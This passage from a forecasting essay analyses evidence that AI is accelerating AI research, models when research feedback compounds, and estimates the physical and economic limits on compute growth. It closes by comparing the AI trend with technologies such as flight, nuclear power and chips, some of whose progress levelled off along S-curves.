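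Some evidence from outside the assessment points in the same direction. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours of active work to make a training program run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or a newer model, Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot did not compare working with AI to working without it, and it covered a single task with an easily measured result.

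Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. Using standard economic assumptions, he calculates that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumes that a line of code is still worth as much as it was, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

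### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), posted the day after the assessment was published. Her argument starts from effective compute, which combines training compute and methods. AI researchers improve only the methods, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the methods must improve more than twice as fast as before for effective compute to grow twice as fast.

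If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods add a tenfold gain, which was Ho's best guess, total progress is 0.7 + 1.0 = 1.7 orders of magnitude a year. Doubling that pace requires 3.4. Training compute still contributes 0.7, so methods must contribute 2.7, which is 2.7 times their earlier 1.0. Cotra's own figure for this multiple is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

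Researchers also need computing for experiments, and AI doesn't directly give them more of it. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

research output = labour^½ × experiment compute^½.

With experiment compute unchanged, doubling research output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. She then adjusts for diminishing returns, because faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner, and after several months it takes still more labour to keep the same pace. She estimates about ten times the labour, but stresses that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days to work for each day that passes outside.

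The square root greatly affects the answer. The table shows how much labour the growth rates above would require, before any adjustment for diminishing returns. The *exponent* is the power to which the formula raises labour, and experiment compute is raised to one minus that power.

| Labour's exponent | Progress 1.4 times as fast | Progress twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.1 times the labour | 4.1 times |
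| 0.5 | 2.8 times | 7.3 times |
| 0.3 | 5.6 times | 27 times |

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain from internal models, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match. Such reports deserve caution, because experienced programmers in a 2025 METR trial believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they had actually worked 19% more slowly. Kwa's estimate of more than twofold is compatible with most of the table. Cotra's conclusion that labour must have sped up more than overall progress is therefore much better supported than the figure of ten.

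Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Progress must reach twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. The company said in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

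### The AI Futures forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, revised its predictions five days after METR's assessment came out. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's figures to a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone (2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November 2026.

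They mainly forecast when a *superhuman AI researcher* will arrive. This is roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Some of their methods use *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, as a proxy for general research ability.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
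| Extend staff reports of how much AI multiplies their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research speed per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, assuming that feedback compounds | Some time in 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold effect in November 2026 | February 2027 |

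All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, though they urge companies to slow it. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave even odds that a superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

The dates agree closely, but they are not independent. Most of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's data, and several directly extrapolate from about a year of change. It is also unclear how much to trust the full model after such an error. It matches the new evidence when only its fastest runs are kept, but Lifland and colleagues could not determine what had been wrong with it. The model's forecast moves later when they also require AI's effect to have been only 1.2-fold in May 2026.

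### When research feedback compounds

Whether feedback keeps speeding progress up depends on how quickly discoveries get harder. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research. But to double efficiency again, the total research ever done must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes

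2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. When r is 1, the faster research exactly offsets the greater difficulty. When r is above 1 each doubling comes sooner than the last, and when it is below 1 each takes longer. The table starts from a first doubling of six months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 256 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 28 months |
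| 1 | Same length | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 8 days |

Estimates of r range from below 1 to well above it, because both parts of the ratio are hard to measure. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho found about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Davidson's later work on the speed of such feedback used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, concludes that software efficiency has probably grown faster than the number of human researchers improving it, so r is probably above 1. If so, AI that could fully automate its own development might produce dramatically more advanced systems within months, even without more computing power.

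The main objection is that computing is scarce, which Forethought also treats as a major obstacle. The calculation above assumes that doubling AI labour doubles research. In Cotra's formula, doubling labour multiplies research by only √2 if the computing for experiments stays fixed. The factor in each step then becomes 2^(1/r − ½), and r must exceed 2 for progress to keep accelerating. Davidson's middle value is well below 2, although the upper part of his range is above it.

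More efficient software can ease the shortage by letting developers run more experiments on the same chips. This helps less if the discoveries that matter show up only at large scale, as Gundlach's work on transformers suggests, because researchers will still need experiments nearly as large as the models they want to improve.

The acceleration at Anthropic doesn't show whether r is above 1. Research speeds up as AI takes over more of the work, whatever the value of r. That speedup ends once AI does nearly all of the work, and from then on, whether progress keeps accelerating depends on r. A company with r at 0.8 could see its pace double for a year or two and then slow down again, even if its AI kept improving.

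### What acceleration adds over fifty years

Newman needs the next fifty years to match the last fifty, so a faster pace gives his argument a margin for error, which depends on how long that pace lasts. If the doubling at Anthropic ended now, the company would have gained one extra year of progress at its old pace, which would make little difference to a forecast for 2075. If the doubled pace spread to the whole field and lasted, twenty-five years would bring as much progress as fifty at the earlier pace. If the pace kept rising, the important events would all come early, as they do in the AI Futures forecast.

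Acceleration matters far more to a forecast for 2030 than to one for 2075. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026. A forty-year career is about 80,000 working hours, which is 12.7 doublings away. At one doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach it in just under four years. At the older rate of one every seven months, it would take about seven and a half years. That difference matters a great deal for planning the next decade, but both dates fall more than forty years before 2075. A forecast for 2075 depends much more on whether the trend continues at all, and on whether an AI with a long time horizon could do nearly everything people can.

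Extending the faster trend for the full fifty years gives an absurd answer. The horizon would double about 167 more times, growing by a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ to far more hours than have passed since the Big Bang. The data also cover too short a period to support such a long forecast. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, a fifty-year forecast from one year of data typically has about five times the error of one from fifty years of data. The formula also assumes that the underlying rate never changes, but AI's rate has changed at least twice since 2010.

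The causes of the recent speed-up are also temporary. Developers can raise reinforcement learning from a small share of training to a large one only once, and AI can take over human researchers' work only until it does all of it. A compounding loop with r well above 1 could continue after that, but it would still be bound by the limits of software and hardware, and would approach them sooner.

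## How long computing power can keep growing

The computing used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year, but it can't keep growing that fast for another fifty years. Fifty years of such growth would multiply it by about 10³⁵. A training run that much larger than Grok 4's would take about 4 × 10⁶¹ operations. Even if each operation used only the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information at room temperature, the run would need all the energy the Sun emits in ten million years.

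Growth will slow at some point, but people have wrongly predicted an early slowdown before. In 2022 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that training was expensive, chips were scarce and a slowdown might already have begun. Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 1,600 times as much computing to train as GPT-3 had in 2020.

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow by 2030.

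| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power, spread over several American sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the training system | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last limit arises because training has to finish one batch of examples before adjusting the model's numbers and starting the next, and adding chips does not remove that wait. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 400 times Grok 4's, would probably be possible by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, later projected about 10²⁹ FLOP. It found no technical obstacle that would clearly stop growth before then, and described investment as the largest uncertainty.

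### The length of a training run

Developers have made their training runs about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. Epoch AI expects this growth to end around May 2027, when runs last about nine months, though it could end anytime from August 2025 to September 2029.

The limit comes from the cost of starting early. Suppose a run has to finish on a fixed date. If the developer starts T years before that date, the run gets T years of computing but misses the improvements in chips and methods made during those years. If those improvements compound at a continuous rate g, the value of the run is proportional to

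T × e^(−gT),

which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. Then g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If methods improve tenfold a year, which was Ho's best guess, it is under five months.

If training runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, training compute will grow about 3.6-fold instead of fivefold. Developers could make up the difference by adding more chips, but they would then reach the other limits sooner.

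### Electric power

Epoch AI calculated the power needed for a 2030 training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model. Meta trained Llama on 16,000 chips that needed 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment, or 27 megawatts in total. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or nearly 6 gigawatts (GW).

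The largest AI data centre today is Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. It can draw about 1 GW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That is more than the city of San Diego uses on average. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that pace, a single site would reach 6 GW around the end of 2028. A developer could also split a training run between sites.

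In 2024 Epoch AI expected electricity to be the first limit on the growth of computing power, but some of its researchers have since argued that it is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Companies can add gas or solar generation within three to five years, and supplying electricity to the chips costs only about 40% as much as the chips.

Over several decades, the limit is the world's electricity supply. AI data centres had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, and the world generates roughly 3,500 GW on average. AI's power use could therefore grow about 100-fold before it matched the world's current generation.

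### Chips and memory

An AI chip needs a logic die to do the calculations, high-bandwidth memory to feed it data, and advanced packaging to join the two. Packaging was the scarcest of these in late 2024 and early 2025, and then memory became scarcer, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). All three makers of this memory have effectively sold out. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck after that.

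Advanced logic is easier to get for now because AI uses a small share of it. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. They can outbid the makers of phones and computers for the rest, but that would increase their supply at most eightfold. Growth beyond that would require more factories.

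Those factories depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, which print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, puts the number of these machines at about 700 by 2030 and the theoretical maximum at 200 GW of AI chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that this bottleneck will cut growth in the world's AI computing from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold a year by 2031.

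Training runs have been growing faster than the chip supply. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, half the rate of training compute. Training compute can keep growing faster only while the largest runs take a growing share of the world's chips. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI estimated that a single frontier run uses about 2.5% of installed capacity. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 100% in just over five years.

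Whole companies face a similar limit. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes more than 80% in five years.

Larger projects also take longer to build. A company can rent a few hundred chips almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building a chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the time a project takes. Investors who wait for returns from one stage before funding the next will therefore invest more slowly. Epoch AI projected that this would delay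 the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Spending shows no sign of this delay yet. The projection was based on OpenAI's stock of computing growing 2.2-fold a year, but in November 2026 Epoch AI found that OpenAI's spending on computing was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold.

### Money

The cost of a frontier training run is growing 3.5-fold a year. The IMF's projection of world output for 2026, given in Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, is $123.6 trillion. If a run costs $1 billion today, its successors would cost as much as a year of world output after

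ln(123,600) / ln(3.5) = 9.4 years.

A starting point of $1 billion is slightly too high. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's database to estimate that the most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Starting from $400 million makes the date less than a year later. The growth rate matters more. Epoch AI's older estimate of 2.4-fold a year gives about 13 years from $1 billion. Even at that slower rate, budgets would have to stop growing as they do now with more than thirty of the fifty years left.

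Developers will reach the limit earlier, because the cost of a training run covers only the time the chips are in use, and somebody has to buy the whole cluster first. According to The Information, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, so a 6 GW site might cost $300 billion.

Total spending is already a noticeable share of the world economy. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720–740 billion in capital investments in 2026 (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports an estimate of $957 billion for nine large cloud companies in 2026 and a forecast of over $1.5 trillion for 2027, an increase of about 60%. Not all of this is for AI. Five more years of 60% growth would bring the total to nearly $16 trillion in 2032, or about 13% of this year's world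 output.

Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI computing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind computing for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the project. Investors lent $34.5 billion of this to buy chips that Anthropic will lease. Broadcom, which helps supply the chips, agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the debt Broadcom backs pays 5.75% interest, while the other $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, whereas The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck. The Anthropic deals support Epoch AI's view for the next few years, but they don't show that lenders could find ten or a hundred times as much.

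### Data

The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D gives the amount of text a run needs. If a developer uses r tokens for each parameter, then D = rN, and

D = √(r × C / 6).

At the traditional ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP needs about 400 trillion tokens. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, argues that many current models need much more because they are "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. This design saves computing power, but its best ratio may be around 240 tokens per active parameter, which would raise the requirement to 1,400 trillion tokens. *AI in 2030* estimates that people have produced between 100 and 1,000 trillion tokens of public text, so developers could use all of it before 2030.

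Developers can train on the same text several times, though each repetition helps less. They can also train on images and video, which might increase the supply of data tenfold or more. Another option is AI-generated text, which developers of reasoning models already rely on. The Chinese company DeepSeek is thought to have started from tens of millions of human-written tokens when it trained its R1 model to reason, and to have generated trillions more.

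Nesov doubted in 2025 that such training gave models new abilities, and suspected that it mostly drew out what they had already learned from human text. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make it less likely that the approach is so limited, but mathematics suits it unusually well because a computer can check the answers. Fifty years of growth would need far more data of this kind. Under the formula, a trillionfold increase in computing needs a millionfold increase in data, and people won't write a million times as much text.

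### Transistors and the minimum energy of computing

Chipmakers improve chips mainly by fitting in more transistors and making each one switch with less energy. Some transistor layers are already only a few atoms thick, and current leaks through them if they get much thinner. *AI in 2030* cites a 2023 analysis by Anson Ho and colleagues that found room for at least a 50-fold improvement in chips. Energy efficiency is improving by about 40% a year, and at that rate a 50-fold gain would take less than twelve years.

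There is also a limit for any device that erases information. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit must release at least

k × T × ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip from 2022, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, or 240 million times as much. But one multiplication erases many bits. If it erases about a thousand, the remaining room is about 240,000-fold, and improvement at 40% a year would exhaust it in 37 years. Colder machines would lower the limit. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle get below it, but nobody has built a useful one at scale.

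### A fifty-year budget

After budgets stop rising, training compute can grow only as fast as price-performance improves. Epoch AI's latest estimate is that price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, but this covers only the period since 2023, and much of the gain came from one new generation of chips. Its earlier estimates of 35–39% a year imply a doubling about every 2.2 years. At that rate, price-performance would improve about 7 million-fold in fifty years (2^(50/2.2)).

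Spending on a single run could rise at most 100,000-fold, from $1 billion to $100 trillion. If the world economy grows by 3% a year, $100 trillion would be nearly a fifth of its output in fifty years. Multiplying the two factors gives 7 × 10¹¹, or roughly 10¹². A run that cost 1% of world output by then would be about 5,000 times as expensive as today's.

| Price-performance | Gain in 50 years | Total, with 100,000 times the spending | Total, with 5,000 times the spending |
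|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 1.7 years | 700 million | 7 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10¹² |
| Doubles every 2.2 years | 7 million | 7 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Doubles every 3 years | 100,000 | 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁸ |
| Doubles every 5 years | 1,000 | 10⁸ | 5 million |
| Improves 50-fold, then stops | 50 | 5 million | 250,000 |

Training compute grew by about fifteen orders of magnitude between 1975 and 2025. Another twelve would come unevenly. At current rates, more than half of them would come in about the first nine years, by which time spending would reach its ceiling.

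The table also leaves out electricity. A nine-month run 7 × 10¹¹ times the size of Grok 4's, on chips 50 times as efficient as the H100, would draw more power than all the sunlight reaching the Earth. If a developer could use all the electricity the world now generates, the same chips could perform about 6 × 10³³ FLOP in nine months, or 12 million times Grok 4's total. So with improved versions of today's chips, computing power can grow by about seven orders of magnitude in the next fifty years, half as many as in the last fifty. Growth much beyond that needs another kind of chip or a far larger energy supply.

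### What a slowdown would do to forecasts

Nesov estimates that the computing power used to train frontier models will grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, when a training system might cost $140 billion. Continuing the trend to 2030 would take $770 billion, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. If spending stops rising and computing power then grows only 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase will take until about 2050. He concludes that if AI doesn't reach the crucial thresholds during this decade's expansion, reaching them could take decades.

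Commenters on his post accepted a slowdown but disputed the details. One expected growth of 1.56-fold a year, because chip production would keep expanding. Another thought progress in AI would not slow visibly until 2031 or 2032, since companies take time to learn how to use the computing power they already have.

Davidson counts each 1% increase in the largest training run as one attempt at AGI. With hardware gains alone, attempts fall from about 160 a year to about 32. If, for illustration, the chance of success were 10% a year during the fast period, it would then fall to about 2%. Failure during the fast period would also suggest that AGI is hard to reach, which should lower the figure further.

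That is a large fall, but even at 2% a year, the chance of success over the remaining 41 years is 56%. A slowdown therefore reduces the probability of science-fiction-grade AI in the 2030s and 2040s much more than the probability by 2075, unless the amount of progress still needed is very large.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate the effect on METR's time horizons. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the gain from better methods. Methods improve according to

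dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is the computing used for experiments, λ is how much experiments help, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Over time, A settles into growing at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If all computing grows half as fast, so do methods, and so does the time horizon.

One analysis uses OpenAI's own spending projections, under which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. It projects that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the past trend implies. For AI that completes them 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years.

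As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Time horizons rose fairly regularly with training compute, although the gains tapered off somewhat for the largest models. A more serious problem is that their model assumes time horizons and computing both grow at constant rates, as they roughly did from 2019 to 2025. METR's latest doubling time for time horizons is about half its earlier one, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Time horizons and computing are evidently less tightly linked than Whitfill and colleagues assumed. Their estimated delays are reasonable only if computing, rather than research labour, limits progress in methods.

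### What could replace the missing growth

Better methods are the most obvious substitute. To keep effective compute growing fifteenfold a year when training compute can grow only 1.37-fold, methods would have to improve elevenfold a year, even though the size of experiments would also be growing more slowly. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) doubts that they could, because he thinks most important innovations take a lot of computing to discover and work only at large scale. He gives about a 10% chance that, within ten years, progress in methods speeds up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubles. AI researchers would have to replace experiments with better reasoning about which experiments to run. The acceleration at Anthropic is some evidence that AI can speed up research, but it happened while the company's supply of computing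 was growing very quickly.

New kinds of hardware would have to take over when today's transistors stop improving. Engineers are working on chips that compute with light and chips that calculate inside the memory to avoid moving data. If conventional chips improve price-performance by a factor of 50, the new hardware would have to improve it by another factor of 140,000 to reach a 7 million-fold gain. It would also have to be cheap to make in enormous numbers. Newman is right that chipmakers have got past apparent dead ends before, but they have never faced a physical limit this close to the end of the period.

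AI could also design better chips and might greatly shorten the design work. Faster design alone wouldn't shorten the 12–18 months it takes to get ASML's machines or the four to five years it takes to build a new factory. For that, AI would have to speed up manufacturing and construction too, probably through robots.

Erdil expects that once AI has automated much of the economy, output will grow fast enough to pay for far more chips, power and data. That growth could take AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it, but it can't help if progress stalls before AI can do most work. In April 2025 he expected AI to take about 20 years to automate all the work that people can do remotely, partly because he thought the industry's revenue growth would slow. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue then grew about fivefold between the end of 2025 and May 2026, to over $47 billion,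 which counts against an early slowdown.

Newman's Ceres scenario has the same limitation. In it, robots land in 2055, at a cost of a trillion dollars, and build data centres alongside their factories. By 2075 Ceres holds ten trillion robots and ten trillion digital minds. The minds all do research, with a trillion of the robots as laboratory technicians, and Newman estimates their effort at about a million times humanity's.

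For this to work, the robots must make every part of themselves, including advanced chips, and correct their own errors without human help. A commenter on Second Thoughts suggested that they might do so without reaching human-level adaptability. Even so, the scenario assumes that the robots required by the second of Newman's three pillars will exist in 2055. It shows how an economy could grow past Earth's limits once AI and robots are good enough, but it isn't evidence that they will be.

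Using Erdil's rough figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second for a human brain, ten trillion minds would perform 10²⁸ operations a second. On chips as efficient as the H100, they would need about 60 times the power of all the sunlight that falls on Ceres, so they would depend on the fusion power that Newman assumes or on much better chips. Even if they all stopped their research to work on a single training run of 10⁴² FLOP, the size that would repeat the growth of the past fifty years, they would take about three million years to finish it.

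## Technologies whose fast progress levelled off, and the rising cost of new ideas

Newman's reasoning would apply to any field that has had fifty years of fast progress, so we can test it on one whose next fifty years we already know. Suppose someone in 1969 looked back at the history of flight. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in an open biplane that averaged about 190 km/h and took 16 hours. Concorde, an airliner designed to cruise at about 2,180 km/h, first flew in March 1969, and two people walked on the Moon that July.

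Speed had risen more than elevenfold. If it had risen by the same factor again, the airliners of 2019 would have flown from London to New York in 13 minutes, at 25,000 km/h, which is not far below the speed of a satellite in orbit. Hopes for space travel were just as high. In August 1969 Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of the Moon rocket, presented a plan to land people on Mars in 1982.

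### What happened to flight

Airliners now cruise at about 900 km/h, roughly as fast as the Boeing 707 did in 1958. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 and has had no supersonic successor. The speed record for a crewed jet aircraft, 3,530 km/h, dates from 1976. The last person to walk on the Moon left it in December 1972, and no crew went beyond low Earth orbit again for more than fifty years. NASA plans to land people on the Moon again but had not done so by December 2026.

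Further increases in speed were expensive because an aircraft flying faster than sound constantly uses energy to make shock waves. Concorde burned about three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. The shock waves also reach the ground as a loud boom, so in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land. Most passengers preferred cheaper tickets to faster flights. Airlines had taken options on more than 70 Concordes, but only 14 entered service.

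Rockets face a steeper version of the same problem. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at speed u and the rocket must gain speed v, then

launch mass / final mass = e^(v/u).

The best chemical fuels in regular use give an exhaust speed, u, of about 4.5 km/s. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, so at least eight tonnes must leave the ground for every tonne that arrives, and each further 4.5 km/s multiplies that ratio by 2.7. But the rockets of 1969 could already reach the Moon, so funding better explains why the visits stopped. The United States beat the Soviet Union to the Moon that year, and NASA's share of federal spending, which had been over 4% in 1966, was down to about 1% by 1975. It is now below 0.5%.

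Aviation kept improving in other ways. Around 1970, airlines worldwide had about one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings, and by around 2020 they had one for every 13.7 million. Our observer would have been right to expect fifty more years of progress but wrong about what would improve.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power levelled off for reasons other than physics. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had 104. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17.5% in 1996 and is now about 9%.

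Rising costs broke the trend. After inflation, many American reactors finished in the 1980s cost several times as much per kilowatt as those finished around 1970. Regulators kept tightening safety rules during construction, so builders had to redo finished work, and high interest rates made every delay expensive. Electricity demand also grew more slowly after 1973, and utilities cancelled many orders. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to more rules, but costs had already been rising for years. The problem has persisted, and two reactors that came into service in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 were seven years late and cost about $35 billion instead of the planned $14 billion.

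South Korea repeatedly built a few standard reactor designs, and its costs fell slowly. The rise in American costs therefore came largely from how the United States built and regulated its reactors.

### Technologies that kept improving

Aircraft and reactors prove little about whether AI will stall, because people who expect it to stall chose them to support that view. Extrapolation would have worked well for computer chips in 1971. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors that year, and in 2024 Nvidia's Blackwell chip, made of two joined dies, had 208 billion. That is about 26 doublings in 53 years, or one every two years.

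Solar cells also kept improving, as did most of the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's cost records, though those records leave out the clear failures. A solar module cost about $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, in constant dollars, and the price has fallen further since.

Some quantities levelled off even in the successful cases. A chip's clock speed, the number of steps it takes per second, rose about 5,000-fold between 1971 and 2004. It has risen only about 1.6-fold since, because faster switching produced too much heat. Standard solar cells can't convert more than about a third of sunlight into electricity, and good commercial panels already convert more than a fifth. Manufacturers kept the main trends going by putting more processors on each chip and making panels more cheaply.

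### The S-curve

An S-curve describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off at a limit. The physicist Theodore Modis has spent decades fitting such curves. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, gives the simplest version, the logistic:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))).

M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time at which X reaches half of it, and a sets how steep the curve is. X grows at a rate proportional both to what it has already gained and to what it has left to gain. Early on, the amount left to gain hardly changes, so the curve is almost exactly exponential.

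The table below shows three quantities that start at 1 and initially double every year. One has no ceiling, and the others have ceilings of a million and a thousand.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 31,700 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 512,000 | 999 |

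After five years, the S-curve and the exponential differ by at most 3%, which ordinary measurement error would hide, even though the S-curve will grow only another 32-fold and the exponential will never stop growing. Once an S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by p/(1 − p). Modis suggests that people can tell the two apart when the gap is 15%, which happens at 13% of the ceiling, when the S-curve still has sevenfold growth to come. Each of METR's time horizons could be off by a factor of about two. The gap becomes that large only at half the ceiling, although a long series of estimates would reveal a bend sooner than a single estimate would.

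The ceiling is even harder to estimate than the shape. Modis reports up to ±75% uncertainty in a ceiling fitted to the early part of a curve, and even that assumes the growth is logistic. The S-curve he fitted to world population since 1900 levels off during this century, while the one he fitted to population since the time of Christ levels off at 1.75 trillion people.

### Modis against Kurzweil

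Kurzweil agrees that individual technologies follow S-curves, and in a reply on the website Edge he described the history of computing as "a cascade of 'S-curves'", one for each paradigm. Computing moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. As one approach neared its limit, engineers turned to the next, and overall computing power kept growing exponentially. Kurzweil does not expect growth to become infinite, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes his doubt that a finite world could produce "infinite knowledge".

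Modis replies that the chain follows a larger S-curve. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries and then ran out. He thinks people can often tell how near a chain is to its end from how quickly one step replaces another. If a computer maker's new models last only 30% as long as its longest-lived model, he would estimate that the underlying technology is about 87% exhausted. But in his own table the steps are equally short when the larger curve has reached only 13% of its ceiling, so you can't tell from short steps alone whether a chain is near its end or its beginning.

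According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil answered that the two men disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off. That is a fair summary, but a forecaster needs to know when they will.

Modis's best-known forecast shows how hard it is to predict where growth will level off. In *The end of the internet rush* (Modis, 2005), he declared the boom years of internet growth over, with growth slowing when 68% of Americans were online. He put the American ceiling at about 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet. In 2012 he expected use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% within a decade, with further growth eventually. Use there is now around 70%.

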